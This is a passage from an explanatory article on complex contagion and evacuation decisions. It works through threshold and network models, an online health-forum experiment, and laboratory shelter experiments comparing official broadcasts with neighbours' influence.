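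In a random regular network, the same 100 people again have four ties each. The two starters know each other and have three other neighbours each. A third person will act only if they are a neighbour of both starters. The chance that such a person exists is about 7%, so action stops at two people roughly 93% of the time. In Morris's terms, the other 98 people usually all have at least three quarters of their ties with one another, well above the half that is enough to block action.

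Even the ring depends on its overlapping ties. If persons 3 and 5 lose their tie, persons 5 and 6 each see only person 4 acting, and action stops spreading on that side. It can still reach them from the other direction, but a second break there would cut off everyone between the two breaks.

Sociologists call this kind of spread *complex contagion*, meaning that people adopt a behaviour only after several of their contacts have done so. A disease or a piece of news can spread through a single contact, so ties between distant people usually speed it up. Centola and Macy (2007), in *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties*, showed that these long ties can slow a complex contagion as thresholds rise. Its spread depends on how wide the bridges between parts of a network are, as well as how far they reach. A wide bridge consists of several ties that together give the next person enough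 neighbours who are already acting.

High network clustering does not guarantee wide bridges. Morris's paper includes a chain of groups in which everyone knows all the members of their own group and one person in each group next to it. Suppose the groups are office departments of nine people. Everyone then has ten contacts, and network clustering is 62%. But if a whole department leaves, each person in the next department sees only one of their ten contacts leave.

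| Network | Ties per person | Network clustering | Highest threshold at which a small group can set off everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring lattice, two neighbours on each side | 4 | 50% | 1/2 |
| Ring lattice, five neighbours on each side | 10 | 67% | 1/2 |
| Chain of departments of nine | 10 | 62% | 1/10 |
| Large random regular network | 10 | Close to 0 | 1/10 |

The chain of departments is almost as clustered as the larger ring, yet action spreads through it only if thresholds are as low as the random network requires. Clustering helps action spread when groups overlap so much that someone at the edge of the action always has a share *q* of acting neighbours, but it contains action when groups are so closed that everyone in them who has not acted has more than 1 − *q* of their neighbours among the group's other non-actors.

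### An experiment with 1,528 people

In *The Spread of Behavior in an Online Social Network Experiment*, Centola (2010) tested the idea with volunteers from health websites. He randomly assigned 1,528 participants to a clustered lattice or a random network and gave each of them six or eight anonymous "health buddies" they could not choose or write to. In each network, one artificial starter sent the first invitations to join an online health forum. Whenever a participant joined, their buddies received an email inviting them to do the same.

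Centola ran six pairs of networks, with 98 to 144 people in each, for three weeks. On average, 54% of people in the clustered networks joined the forum, compared with 38% in the random ones, and joining spread more than four times as fast in the clustered networks. People were significantly more likely to join after a second invitation than after one, and a third raised the likelihood again, but by less. Fewer than 15% of those who joined after one invitation came back to the forum, compared with more than 30% after two and 40% after three.

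People were randomly assigned to the two conditions and had the same number of buddies in both, so the difference is good evidence that network structure had an effect. But many participants joined after one invitation, so the random networks did not stall at one or two people, as they would have if everyone had needed two invitations.

The set-up also differs from a fire in a way that favours action, because participants were told when a buddy joined but not when a buddy ignored an invitation. In a smoky room, people can see who stays as well as who leaves, and each person who stays lowers the share of neighbours acting. Centola expected more demanding behaviours to need more reinforcement and so to depend even more on network clustering. But if passive neighbours count against acting, higher thresholds could also turn close-knit groups into the blocking groups that Morris described.

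### What happens when people sometimes act early

The comparison between the ring and the random network assumes that nobody acts after seeing just one actor. In *Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions* (2018; final version in *Nature Human Behaviour*, 2024), Eckles, Mossel and colleagues found that relaxing this assumption slightly can reverse the result. In their model, people always act when two neighbours do, and act with a small probability ε in each round when only one does.

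In the random network of 100 people, the two starters usually have six neighbours between them who each see one actor. If ε is 5%, one of the six will act after about four rounds on average, and each new actor exposes more people to the behaviour. If ε is 0.1%, a third actor takes 167 rounds on average to appear, and by then the behaviour has long since spread through the whole ring lattice.

Eckles and colleagues calculated when long ties begin to spread action. They started with a ring lattice with four ties per person, kept everyone's ties to the two people beside them, and replaced the others with random long ties. At first, action spreads slowly along the ring, because people rarely act after seeing only one actor. Once the stretch of actors is somewhat longer than √*n*, where *n* is the population size, two of its long ties probably lead to the same distant person, who sees two actors,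 acts, and starts a new stretch.

The whole process takes roughly √*n*/ε rounds, ignoring a factor that grows very slowly, whereas the original ring takes between *n*/4 and *n*/2. The rewired network is therefore faster in large populations if ε is well above 1/√*n*. In simulations with 1,000 people, it was faster once ε exceeded 0.0074. The required probability rises with the number of acting neighbours people normally need. In a population of 10,000, it is on the order of 1% for two neighbours and 10% for four.

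They also simulated spread on real social networks from villages in China, India and Uganda and from American colleges on Facebook, with ε at 5%. Moving a random tenth of the ties reduced the average time for action to reach 90% of people in all five sets of networks. Adding random ties sped up the spread more than adding ties between people who already shared a neighbour. In the Chinese villages, adding 10% more ties at random had a larger effect than adding 25% more between people with a shared neighbour.

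These results depend on people usually continuing to act once they have started, which is more realistic for leaving a building than for standing up to look around. If people in the model reconsider at every step, most of those who acted early stop before anyone joins them, and long ties lose their advantage. The model also measures success by how quickly action spreads. If early action is always possible and nobody goes back, everyone in a connected network eventually acts, even when there is no danger.

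Centola's participants sometimes acted on a single example too, yet the behavior spread faster in clustered networks. One likely reason is that each buddy who joined sent one email, while a person in the model of Eckles and colleagues gets a new chance to act in every round. Centola's networks were also small. With about 100 people, 1/√*n* is 10%, so people would have to act on a single example fairly often for long ties to help.

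Which account fits an emergency better depends on how long one person's example keeps influencing others. If the influence fades quickly, people need to see several examples, and action spreads further through overlapping groups. If the example stays visible, as when a neighbour's desk sits empty while smoke thickens, a person has many chances to act on it, and long ties should help. In Kinateder and Warren's experiment in a real room, a few people left even though their only companion stayed, which suggests that a strict threshold describes evacuation poorly.

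Newer work has not settled the matter. *Long ties across networks accelerate the spread of social contagions* (2024), the journal's summary of the Eckles paper, presents the finding as contrary to previous thinking. *Emergent Directedness in Social Contagion* (2025) still starts from the view that single ties are not enough for complex contagion and that ordinary measures of network distance predict its path poorly. In *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* (2026), simulated LLM agents never adopted a belief without social reinforcement and almost always did with it. Under marginal conditions, beliefs reached an average of 67% of the agents in clustered networks and 43% in random ones. Both sides of the debate expect clustering to help when adoption strictly requires reinforcement, as it did here.

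The same simulations showed how hard it can be to undo a belief once it has spread. The researchers added agents who never gave up the belief. Once everyone shared it, the researchers removed this pressure, but the other agents kept believing even though they were free to stop. A false alarm that spread this way would outlast whatever started it, unlike the cascades in the previous section, which a modest public signal could break.

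### More starters, and which error the network reduces

Action does not spread easily through a random network when it starts with just two people side by side. In a real incident, though, people scattered through a building may notice something and act on their own. Suppose again that everyone has four ties and follows when two neighbours act. In a large random network, action spreads to practically everyone once more than about one person in nine has acted unprompted. Below that level, only a few others join.

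A ring needs far fewer starters. Two are enough if they are within four places of each other, because someone else then sees both. If five people chosen at random from a ring of 100 act, the whole ring follows about 60% of the time. On a much longer ring with the same share of starters, everyone follows almost every time.

Suppose that 5% of people act unprompted in a harmless incident and 20% do so in a real fire. If everyone decided alone, those would be the final figures. In the large random network, 5% grows to about 7%, while 20% grows to nearly everyone. On the ring, everyone evacuates in the fire, but everyone usually evacuates in the harmless incident too, so network clustering here adds false alarms without preventing any misses.

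If the fire is so faint at first that only 5% of people react to it, almost everyone on the random network stays in the building, while almost everyone on the ring usually gets out. Overlapping clusters therefore reduce misses when few people have noticed the danger, but they spread those people's mistakes just as efficiently. The number of people who act unprompted matters as much as the ties between them, and a broadcast can change that number across the whole population at once.

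## Broadcast plus network: a model of evacuation

In Granovetter's threshold model, a person either acts unprompted or waits for enough others to act. Official warnings usually work more gradually. During a hurricane or a wildfire, updates arrive for hours or days. Each one can raise a resident's belief in the danger a little, while seeing neighbours stay home lowers it. In *Collective Decision Dynamics in the Presence of External Drivers*, Bassett, Alderson and Carlson (2012) modelled these competing influences as a broadcast and a social network. They found that whether services such as Facebook and Twitter help bring a group to action depends on how much weight people give one another compared with the broadcast.

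### A hidden opinion and a visible action

Each person in the model has an opinion *S*, a number from 0 to 1 that represents how likely they think the disaster is. Others learn this opinion only if the person tells them. Each person also has a visible action *X*, which is 1 if they have evacuated and 0 if they have not. A person evacuates once *S* reaches their threshold τ.

Time moves in steps. At each step, a person's new opinion is a weighted average of their old opinion, whatever they learn from neighbours, and the broadcast if it reaches them. The old opinion and the broadcast each have a weight of 1. Each neighbour has a weight of *d*, the *influence parameter*, which runs from 0 (neighbours count for nothing) to 1 (one neighbour counts as much as one official message). When people tell each other their opinions, person *j* follows this rule:

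*S*ⱼ(*t* + 1) = [*S*ⱼ(*t*) + *d* Σ *a*ᵢⱼ(*t*) *S*ᵢ(*t*) + *u*ⱼ(*t*)] / [1 + *d* Σ *a*ᵢⱼ(*t*) + *u*ⱼ(*t*)]

Here *a*ᵢⱼ is 1 if *j* hears from neighbour *i* in that step and 0 if not, and *u*ⱼ is 1 if the broadcast reaches *j* and 0 if not. The broadcast always has the value 1, meaning that the disaster is certain. When people see only what their neighbours do, the visible action *X*ᵢ takes the place of the opinion *S*ᵢ, and *b*ᵢⱼ records who sees whom:

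*S*ⱼ(*t* + 1) = [*S*ⱼ(*t*) + *d* Σ *b*ᵢⱼ(*t*) *X*ᵢ(*t*) + *u*ⱼ(*t*)] / [1 + *d* Σ *b*ᵢⱼ(*t*) + *u*ⱼ(*t*)]

A neighbour with an opinion of 0.49 and a threshold of 0.5 contributes 0.49 to the average under the rule where people share opinions, but 0 under the rule where they see only actions. When *d* is 0, both rules describe a broadcast with no network.

Bassett and colleagues simulated 100 people for up to 1,000 steps, with every opinion starting at 0. In each run, each person had a fixed chance of receiving the broadcast at each step, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, so some people heard nearly every update and others hardly any. Every pair of people was connected, but how often they made contact ranged from every step to only 2% of steps. On average, a person heard from or saw about 67 of the 99 others in each step.

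### The broadcast on its own

If a person has no neighbours, the first broadcast moves their opinion from 0 to (0 + 1)/(1 + 1), or 0.5. The next two move it to 0.75 and then 0.875. Each broadcast halves the remaining distance to 1, so after *k* broadcasts *S* = 1 − 1/2ᵏ. The opinion stays the same in steps without a broadcast. A person with a threshold of 0.5 leaves after one broadcast, and a person with a threshold of 0.9 leaves after four. Bassett and colleagues print a different formula, 1 − 1/(*k* + 1), which does not match their own update rule from the second broadcast onward.

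Nobody influences anybody here, so this setting is the isolated benchmark. If everyone has a threshold of 0.5, the update rule implies that on average 50% of people have left after one step, 90% after nine steps and 99% after 99 steps. The last few take so long because the broadcast rarely reaches them.

### Sharing opinions: together, but later

When people in the simulations shared their opinions at full influence (*d* = 1), everyone's opinions rose smoothly and almost in unison, but more slowly than with the broadcast alone. If everyone had the same threshold, nobody evacuated for a long time and then everyone did within a few steps. If thresholds were spread evenly between 0 and 1, this tipping point disappeared and the number of evacuees rose gradually.

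The delay occurs because other people's opinions dilute the broadcast. A person who hears the first broadcast averages it with their own opinion and those of about 67 others, all of them 0, so their opinion rises to about 0.014 (1/69) instead of the 0.5 it would reach from the broadcast alone. In a typical step, only half the group hears the broadcast. Under the update rule, the average opinion therefore takes about 95 steps to reach 0.5, compared with three when people hear only the broadcast.

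But sharing does not delay everybody. With sharing and a common threshold of 0.5, nearly everyone has left by step 100, including people the broadcast never reached, who have learned from the others. With the broadcast alone, an average of 99 people out of 100 have left by then, most of them much earlier, but 63% of groups still have at least one person who has heard nothing. Sharing opinions at full influence therefore makes the typical person leave much later but gets the last person out sooner. A study that measures average departure time and one that measures how long a building takes to empty could reach opposite conclusions about the same network.

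### Seeing only actions: stagnation and cascades

Results were much less predictable when people could see only whether others had left. With full influence and a common threshold of 0.5, nobody evacuated in any run, although the broadcast continued throughout. When thresholds varied evenly between 0 and 1, some runs stalled from the start, some stopped after part of the group had left, early or late, and in others everyone left. Half the group evacuated within 1,000 steps in only 2,127 of 5,000 runs (43%). Most of those runs reached the halfway point quickly, but a few took hundreds of steps. With the same varied thresholds and no network, the update rule implies that 80% of people would have left by step nine.

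Bassett and colleagues knew of no exact solution for this setting and relied on simulation. A rough calculation from their update rule, which is not in their paper, accounts for much of what they found. Suppose that the broadcast arrives at every step and that a person sees *k* neighbours, *m* of whom have left for good. The person's opinion stops changing when

*S* = (*S* + *dm* + 1)/(2 + *dk*), which gives *S* = (*dm* + 1)/(*dk* + 1).

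Before anyone has left, *m* is 0, so opinions can rise no higher than 1/(1 + *dk*). A person can therefore leave first only if their threshold τ is at most 1/(1 + *dk*).

With 67 observed neighbours and *d* = 1, that ceiling is 1/68, or about 0.015. However often the authorities repeat their warning, nobody with a threshold above that will be the first to leave. With *d* = 0.01, the ceiling is 1/1.67, or about 0.60, so somebody with a threshold of 0.5 leaves after hearing two broadcasts in a row, even if all 67 neighbours are still at home. A group in which everyone has a threshold of 0.5 switches from complete evacuation to complete stagnation when *d* rises past about 0.015, the point where *dk* = 1.

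The same formula helps explain the erratic runs. If a share *r* of the neighbours have left, opinions settle at *r* + (1 − *r*)/(1 + *dk*). At full influence this value is barely above *r*, so people leave roughly when the share of their neighbours who have left reaches their own threshold. Since the thresholds are evenly spread, the group is very close to Granovetter's borderline case, where one gap in the sequence of thresholds can halt the evacuation.

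The broadcast pushes people only slightly towards action. If everyone saw a representative sample of the group, 23% of groups would have nobody with a threshold low enough to start, and in another 12% one person would leave and nobody would follow. Only about 13% of groups would pass the halfway mark. The simulated figure is higher, at 43%, probably because people see a different selection of neighbours at each step. Occasionally someone sees an unusually large share of evacuees, which can prompt them to leave when the true share in the group would not. This would also explain why some runs stalled for a long time before moving.

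The average threshold was again a poor predictor, since it was 0.5 both in the groups that never moved and in the ones that sometimes did. Munif, Couthures and colleagues (2026) found the same in *Robust Action Clusters and Cascades in Opinion Dynamics with Heterogeneous Action Thresholds*, using a similar model without a broadcast, in which people also have hidden opinions and see only each other's actions. In one example, an action spread from four people to all eleven when thresholds varied, but never left the original four when everyone had the average thresholds.

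### Why a weak network can help

Bassett and colleagues then varied the influence parameter, *d*. Strong influence held opinions down, but with *d* = 0.001 the average opinion at first lagged behind its level at *d* = 0.0001 and later overtook it. They found this pattern for both shared opinions and observed actions. When they examined shared opinions in more detail, they found that an influence of 0.001 mostly helped, 0.01 first hindered and then helped, and 0.1 or more mostly hindered.

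The update rule suggests why. A network holds back people who hear every broadcast, because they also pay attention to neighbours who have not yet reacted, but it helps people the broadcast never reaches, who have no other way of learning about the danger. The table shows both effects for people who see 67 neighbours' actions. Its figures, like the settling point, are calculated from the rule and are not results from the paper.

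| Influence *d* | Highest opinion from constant broadcasts while all neighbours stay | Opinion after ten steps with no broadcast, once all neighbours have left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.0001 | 0.99 | 0.06 |
| 0.001 | 0.94 | 0.48 |
| 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| 0.1 | 0.13 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.015 | 1.00 |

Raising the influence *d* from 0.0001 to 0.001 hinders regular listeners very little and greatly helps people the broadcast misses. Raising it beyond 0.01 brings almost no further benefit and sharply lowers the ceiling on listeners' opinions. The effect depends on the product *dk*, so an influence of 0.01 is negligible in a family of four but substantial among 67 contacts. With shared opinions there is no permanent ceiling, since neighbours' opinions rise too, but the same dilution slows everyone down.

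The benefit in the model is modest. In the plot, average opinion is at most about 0.05 higher at *d* = 0.001 than at *d* = 0.0001. This comparison does not include a group with no network.

A higher average opinion also does not always mean earlier action. One broadcast brings a person's opinion to exactly 0.5 if they have no neighbours, but only to 0.484 if they have 67 inactive neighbours and *d* = 0.001, so someone with those neighbours and a threshold of 0.5 has to wait for a second message. Bassett and colleagues conclude that a weak network can help the entire population act sooner, but their evidence supports this best for people who rarely hear the broadcast.

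### What "clustering" means here

Bassett and colleagues write in their summary that social networks lead to "clustering and cohesive action", meaning that people have similar opinions and act close together in time. They report no separate regions of action and inaction, so action is clustered in time but not in the network.

The network Bassett and colleagues used gives such regions little chance to form. Everyone is tied to everyone else and contact rates are random, so there are no close-knit neighbourhoods. They suspected that the averaging rule mattered even more, because it keeps pulling outliers back towards the group, and they expected regions to appear under other rules. They also expected a network based on real neighbourhoods to weaken cascades.

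The model's update rule can produce separate regions if the network contains a tight group, such as the five colleagues in the previous section, who had one outside contact each. Suppose each colleague has a threshold of 0.5 and *d* is 1. Even if every outside contact has left and the broadcast arrives at every step, the colleagues' opinions settle at (1 + 1)/(5 + 1), or one third, and all five stay. If *d* is 0.1, constant broadcasts can raise their opinions to 0.67 even when none of their contacts have left, and they leave.

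Munif and colleagues prove that Morris's condition for blocking groups holds almost unchanged for people whose opinions depend partly on the past, when they can only stay or leave and there is no broadcast. A constant broadcast acts like one more outsider who has already left, and a tight group can resist it if the broadcast has little enough weight.

An outside signal can fail to bring people together in other ways. *Analysis of a continuous opinion and discrete action dynamics model* (Couthures, Mongaillard and colleagues, 2024) describes residents of a town who respond to one another's actions and to information about shared pollution. They settle into polarised clusters when the signal is weakly connected to their opinions, but when the connection is strong, their behaviour cycles or becomes chaotic.

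### Silence as evidence of safety

The strongest assumption in Bassett and colleagues' model is that a neighbour who has not left contributes a 0 to the average, whether that neighbour has studied the warning and dismissed it or has not heard it. The same 0 is counted again at every new contact, even though the neighbour has provided no new information. At the start of each run nobody has heard of the danger, so people who learn of it are reassured by neighbours who don't yet know about it.

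The main result would reverse if this one assumption changed, so that people took account of neighbours who had left but ignored those who had not. The update for observed actions would become (*S* + *dm* + *u*)/(1 + *dm* + *u*), which can never be lower than the old *S*. Opinions would have no ceiling below 1, the network would never hold anyone back compared with deciding alone, and stronger influence would only make people leave sooner.

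Setting *d* = 1 implies that 67 inactive contacts on a social network count 67 times as much as one official message. Experiments such as Kinateder and Warren's show that people react to inaction, but none shows that it carries this much weight. Most people on such a network would not notice that someone had not posted about leaving.

A broadcast can also prompt people to act directly, without competing with their neighbours' influence. *Kinetics of social contagion* (Ruan, Iñiguez and colleagues, 2015) gives each person a small constant chance of acting on outside information, whatever their neighbours do. People also act once a set share of their neighbours have acted, except for those who permanently refuse, who may be a minority or a majority.

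In this model, everyone except the refusers eventually acts, and neighbours can only make them act sooner. Neighbours who don't act have no effect beyond failing to speed others up. In simulations of 10,000 people with an average of seven ties and a threshold of 20%, action spread in fast cascades when refusers made up less than about 70% of the population. Above that share, it spread slowly, mostly through people acting on outside information.

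A crowd can therefore ignore a warning indefinitely in Bassett and colleagues' model, where neighbours undo the effect of each message before the next one arrives, but not in Ruan and colleagues' model, where each new message has a chance of prompting someone to act regardless of what came before.

### A broadcast that is never wrong

In the 2012 simulations, the disaster is certain and every message is correct. False alarms cannot occur, so a faster response always counts as better. The simulations measure how a network affects misses, but not how it affects false alarms.

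Under the update rule, watching neighbours can prevent a false evacuation but delay a necessary one. Suppose everyone has a threshold of 0.5 and the authorities send one mistaken warning, which reaches half the group. If people hear only the broadcast, everyone who receives the warning leaves. If each person also watches 67 neighbours with *d* = 0.01, the warning raises recipients' opinions to only 0.37 and nobody leaves. In a real disaster, these same people leave after two messages in a row. A first mover whom the broadcast reaches in half of all steps therefore takes six steps on average to leave, compared with two if they hear only the broadcast.

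Moderate influence would thus filter out isolated mistakes but cause a short delay, which may be worthwhile where false alarms are common and the danger grows slowly. At full influence, the group also ignores single false warnings, but it ignores a true warning even when it is repeated a thousand times. If the authorities repeat a mistake, the filter at *d* = 0.01 fails, because the rule treats each repetition as new evidence.

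*Collective Decision Dynamics in Group Evacuation* (Schlesinger, Nguyen and colleagues, 2016), a later paper from the same laboratory, drops the assumption that disaster is certain. It fits a model to decisions from an experiment in which the disaster might not strike and participants lost points for leaving needlessly.

### Agreeing on when to leave

More recent models change what people learn from each other. *Binary Decision Process in Pre-Evacuation Behavior* (Wang, Luh and colleagues, 2025) describes a model in which everyone hears an alarm at the same moment and has an intended departure time instead of an opinion about the danger. At each step, people move their intended time partway towards a weighted average of the intended times of those they listen to. They leave when their intended time arrives.

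In one example, three people intend to leave after 5, 13 and 21 minutes. In one version of it, they converge on about 12.5 minutes, close to the 13-minute average they would have had alone, but the slowest person leaves more than eight minutes earlier and the quickest more than seven minutes later. If the quickest person listens mainly to the slowest, the three agree sooner but leave later, at about 14 minutes. A group that agrees quickly may therefore still be slow to leave.

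If the quickest person becomes stubborn, the agreed departure time falls to about 10 minutes, but the group now needs 11 minutes to agree on it. Wang and colleagues call a consensus effective only if people reach it before the agreed time. Otherwise, people leave separately, each at their own time, or, if they are closely attached, wait for each other and leave late.

One stubborn person helps in this example because they intended to leave early, which the model assumes is right. Someone equally stubborn about waiting 21 minutes would delay the others. Wang and colleagues did not calibrate the model to real evacuations, so the figures illustrate a mechanism rather than predict actual delays.

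### Copying the neighbours who do best

*Effects of Property Recovery Incentives and Social Interaction on Self-Evacuation Decisions* (Krisnanda, Chiong et al., 2026) simulates 5,000 households planning for a disaster. Each household has two to nine ties, in a network that combines close-knit neighbourhoods with some long ties. The payoff from each tie depends on whether the two households it connects plan to leave or stay, and a household tends to copy neighbours whose total payoff is higher. Unlike evacuees in most of the models above, households can change their minds repeatedly.

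In one set of runs, a fixed share of households, selected in order from the best connected down, initially planned to leave, and the rest were assigned initial plans at random. When the government offered no money for leaving, the outcome changed abruptly as that share approached 57%. At 56.98%, an average of 38% of households evacuated, and at 57% all of them did. Just below the tipping point, runs with identical settings ended with either all households or about 40% of them leaving.

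When half of the randomly assigned households started out planning to leave, nearly four fifths of the whole population did. In the lower outcome, the community therefore collectively abandoned a plan that most of its members had started with. In one case this happened only after some 1,200 steps, when the community had seemed settled on leaving.

The exact position of the tipping point deserves little weight. The difference between 56.98% and 57% is a single household, each figure is an average of only five runs, and repeated runs near that point end differently by chance. When all the households outside the chosen share initially planned to stay, there was no sudden jump.

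The payoffs also raise a question about why evacuation spreads. Without a financial incentive, staying pays more than leaving on every tie. If the neighbour leaves, a household gets 0.47 for staying and 0.30 for leaving, and if the neighbour stays, it gets 0.42 and 0.40. (The paper's own formula gives 0.31 instead of 0.47, which still favours staying.)

Leaving spreads in the model because Krisnanda and colleagues sum each household's payoffs over all its ties. A household that plans to leave while all nine of its neighbours stay has a total payoff of 3.6. A household with four ties that stays along with all its neighbours has a total of 1.68, so it may copy the household that plans to leave, even though leaving earns less per tie. The conclusion that governments should target well-connected "influencers" follows partly from summing payoffs. If households compared average payoffs instead,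 being well connected would not in itself make a household worth copying.

The payoffs cover property, protection and services, but not the risk to life. Before any incentives, the expected damage to a home is the same whether its owners leave or stay. The model can therefore show when a community tips towards leaving or staying, but not which outcome would be the mistake.

### When the people who know have left

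In Bassett and colleagues' model, evacuees remain visible to everyone, so each departure keeps encouraging others, but in reality people who have driven away can no longer knock on doors. *The coupled spread of information and potential-driven motion in evacuating agent populations* (Jasperson, Dehay and colleagues, 2026) simulates 1,000 people, 100 of whom know about the danger at the start. Anyone who comes close to an informed person receives the warning and, after a delay, becomes informed too. Informed people then move away from hazards and towards a safe area.

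When informed people had nowhere to go and barely moved, about 355 of the 1,000 never received the warning. When they headed for safety across open ground, they passed others on the way, and only about 99 never received it. Adding marked routes brought 500 people to the safe area instead of 409, but the number who never received the warning rose to about 146. People on a fast, narrow route pass fewer uninformed people. Those left uninformed were disproportionately close to the hazards.

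In this model, the warning has not reached uninformed people, but they do not reassure anyone else. Social information can therefore only reduce misses, and the design of the warning routes affects how many it prevents. Better routes do not help people who hear the warning but do not respond. Jasperson and colleagues gave 300 of the 1,000 people a delay longer than the simulation, and about 30% of those who received the warning never moved, whatever the routes.

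Jasperson and colleagues suggest posting wardens near the hazard who stay to pass on the warning instead of leaving at once. They offer this as a hypothesis to test, and did not calibrate the model to any real evacuation.

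## Fifty people, one shelter: broadcast against neighbours in the laboratory

In the 2012 simulation model, a crowd could ignore a true warning for ever because its members kept looking at one another. The model's three designers then helped test how real people divide their attention between a broadcast and their neighbours. Carlson, Alderson and colleagues (2014) describe the experiment in *Measuring and Modeling Behavioral Decision Dynamics in Collective Evacuation*. They ran it in May 2012 with 50 students at the University of California, Santa Barbara.

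The students went through 47 simulated disasters, each lasting up to a minute. They started each one with 100 points and could press a button to leave for a shelter, but could not go back. Their pay depended on their total score, and a leaderboard showed everyone's rank.

Each computer had two screens, and a student could view only one at a time. The disaster screen showed a clock, a table of possible losses and the current probability of a strike, which was given in tenths and updated every second. On the social screen, students could click on each neighbour to see whether they were at home, in the shelter or stranded outside a full one. If the neighbour was in the shelter, the screen gave the number of their place, so a student who saw a neighbour in place 18 could tell that at least 18 places were taken. Both screens had the button for leaving.

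Students who stayed at home lost no points if the disaster missed and the most points if it struck. Those who reached the shelter lost fewer points if it struck, but also lost some if it missed. In either case, those who left too late to get a place lost an amount between the other two groups' losses.

| What varied | Settings | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbours | Three ring lattices with 2, 4 or 6 neighbours each, and five random networks with 1 to 10 (4 on average) | To see how often people seek social information when they have more or fewer sources, in networks that pass it on quickly or slowly |
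| Course of the disaster | 23 sequences of probabilities, many of them repeated | To compare other settings under the same risk |
| Shelter places | 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 | To vary competition |
| Timing | Strike possible only at 60 seconds, or at any time from 30 to 60 seconds | To vary time pressure |
| Losses | Three tables | To vary the severity of the disaster |

### Where people looked

Students spent most of their time on the disaster screen and were viewing it when they made 99% of their decisions to leave. Departures peaked when the stated probability was 0.7, and about 90% of them came before the probability rose above 0.8.

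Students with more neighbours spent longer on the social screen. The correlation was 0.87, but it seems to have been calculated from ten averages, one for each possible number of neighbours, which hides the variation between individuals. Time on the social screen did not predict a student's score. But with 50 participants, a correlation weaker than about 0.28 would not have been statistically significant, so the study could have missed a modest positive or negative effect.

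The 99% figure is weak evidence that neighbours had no influence. A student could check the social screen, switch back and then leave because of what the neighbours had done. More importantly, everyone saw the same probability at the same moment, so nobody had private information about the danger, and a neighbour's decision to stay home was not evidence of safety. The neighbours' status was mainly useful for judging how fast the shelter was filling.

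Students who focused on the broadcast were therefore using the better source. Their behaviour does not show how they would treat neighbours who might know more than they did, as in experiments where only one person learns the truth.

Every scenario also included a social screen, so the experiment had no benchmark for how people decide without social information. Carlson and colleagues do not report whether the ring lattices and random networks produced different numbers of departures. The experiment therefore cannot show whether seeing neighbours reduced misses, false alarms or neither.

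### A rate instead of a threshold

For each stated probability *p*, Carlson and colleagues counted how many students were still at home and how many of those left within the next second. They fitted this formula to the results:

chance of leaving in the next second = Λ*p*ⁿ / (*p*ⁿ + *k*ⁿ)

Λ is the maximum rate, which people approach when a strike is almost certain. *k* is the probability at which the rate reaches half its maximum, so it acts as a soft threshold. The exponent *n* controls how sharply the rate rises around *k*, and with *n* above about 20 the formula would behave almost like a switch. The best fit was Λ = 0.28, *k* = 0.72 and *n* = 11.9.

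| Stated probability of a strike | Chance of leaving in the next second | Still at home after ten seconds at that probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4% | 96% |
| 0.7 | 11.7% | 29% |
| 0.9 | 26.2% | 5% |

At a stated probability of 0.7, someone with the strict threshold of 0.72 used in the earlier simulations would never leave, but under the fitted formula 71% of people leave within ten seconds.

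Departures peaked at a probability of 0.7, even though the rate is higher at 0.9, because most of the students who were going to leave had gone before the probability reached 0.9. These earlier departures also affect the estimate of Λ. The measured rate fell significantly between 0.8 and 0.9, although individual students showed no consistent drop. Students who reacted quickly had already left, so the measurements at high probabilities came mostly from slower ones.

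Individual students made different errors. The top scorers' departure rates rose steeply at a stated probability of around 0.7, while the lowest scorers rarely left at any probability and so had many misses. One low scorer was an exception, leaving more often than anyone else, usually much too early, and had many false alarms. Carlson and colleagues calculate that a strict threshold between 0.6 and 0.7 would have scored best if people had considered only the stated probability.

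A refined formula accounts for competition and time pressure. It lowers *k* from 0.70 when there are 50 places to 0.62 when there are 10, with *n* at 9.3. If the stated probability is 0.6 and the disaster could strike at any moment, the chance of leaving in the next second is 7% with 50 places and 16% with 10. At a stated probability of 0.8, the chances are much closer, 29% and 34%. The size of this effect is uncertain because the standard deviation of the estimated slope is half the slope.

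Time pressure had a larger effect. In scenarios where the disaster could strike from 30 seconds onwards, the maximum rate was 0.07 before that point and 0.37 after it. When students knew that the disaster could strike only at 60 seconds, the maximum rate was 0.13.

The refined formula uses only six fitted numbers but closely matches behaviour in most of the 47 scenarios, even when Carlson and colleagues fitted it without the scenario they were predicting. None of the six numbers represents what neighbours did, which suggests that copying was not a major cause of departures, although the fitted rates could include a steady influence from neighbours.

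### Acting together without copying

In one scenario with 40 shelter places and a known end time, students waited for the risk to become clearer and then rushed to leave near the end. More left than the shelter could hold, so some were stranded. In another, the disaster could strike from 30 seconds onwards, and more than half the group left at about that moment, but the disaster then missed.

A graph of either scenario would resemble a cascade in Granovetter's threshold model, with a long quiet period followed by a sudden wave. The wave doesn't require copying, because everyone is responding to the same signal, as with a siren. If 50 people all follow the first fitted formula and never see one another, one person leaves every five or six seconds at a stated probability of 0.5. If the probability jumps to 0.8, about 11 leave in the next second and 35 have left after five seconds.

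A weakening signal can help distinguish this from copying. In a trial from a later experiment that Schlesinger and colleagues modelled, departures surged after the stated probability jumped from 0.4 to 0.7, then levelled off when it fell from 0.8 to 0.5. If people had mainly been copying each other, the growing number of evacuees should have kept prompting others to leave.

Competition can also make people act together. Each departure leaves one fewer place in the shelter, so everyone else has a reason to hurry even if the departure provides no information about the danger. In Chamley and Gale's investment model, people wait because they can learn from what others do, but when places are scarce, waiting while others leave increases the risk of missing out on a place.

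A shared signal also leads people to make the same mistakes. In the hardest scenario, the stated probability rose to 0.9 before falling, and the disaster missed, but all 50 students had already left. Leaving at 0.9 was sensible, and 50 isolated people watching the same broadcast would probably have left too, so the network may not have caused this false alarm.

Other early departures were harder to justify. In six scenarios, everyone had a place and knew that the disaster could strike only at 60 seconds, so the best strategy was to wait until just before then. In three of these, many students left much earlier, often after about 30 seconds, and in two of the three they lost points as a result. They waited longer when the same sequences of probabilities came up again.

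Students also left unusually early in two scenarios with only ten places. Both came straight after scenarios in which many people had been stranded. Carlson and colleagues could not tell whether the students were reacting to that experience, the extreme scarcity or time pressure.

### Five places for fifty people

Because students had spent so little time on the social screen, the laboratory put everything on one screen for its next experiment and required people in some trials to leave as a group. Nguyen, Han and colleagues (2016), in *Collective Decision Dynamics in Group Evacuation: Behavioral Experiment and Machine Learning Models*, report the results of 128 trials of up to 30 seconds each, which they ran in March 2015 with 50 participants. The shelter had 5, 25 or 50 places, and participants started each trial with 10 points. The losses were the same in every trial:

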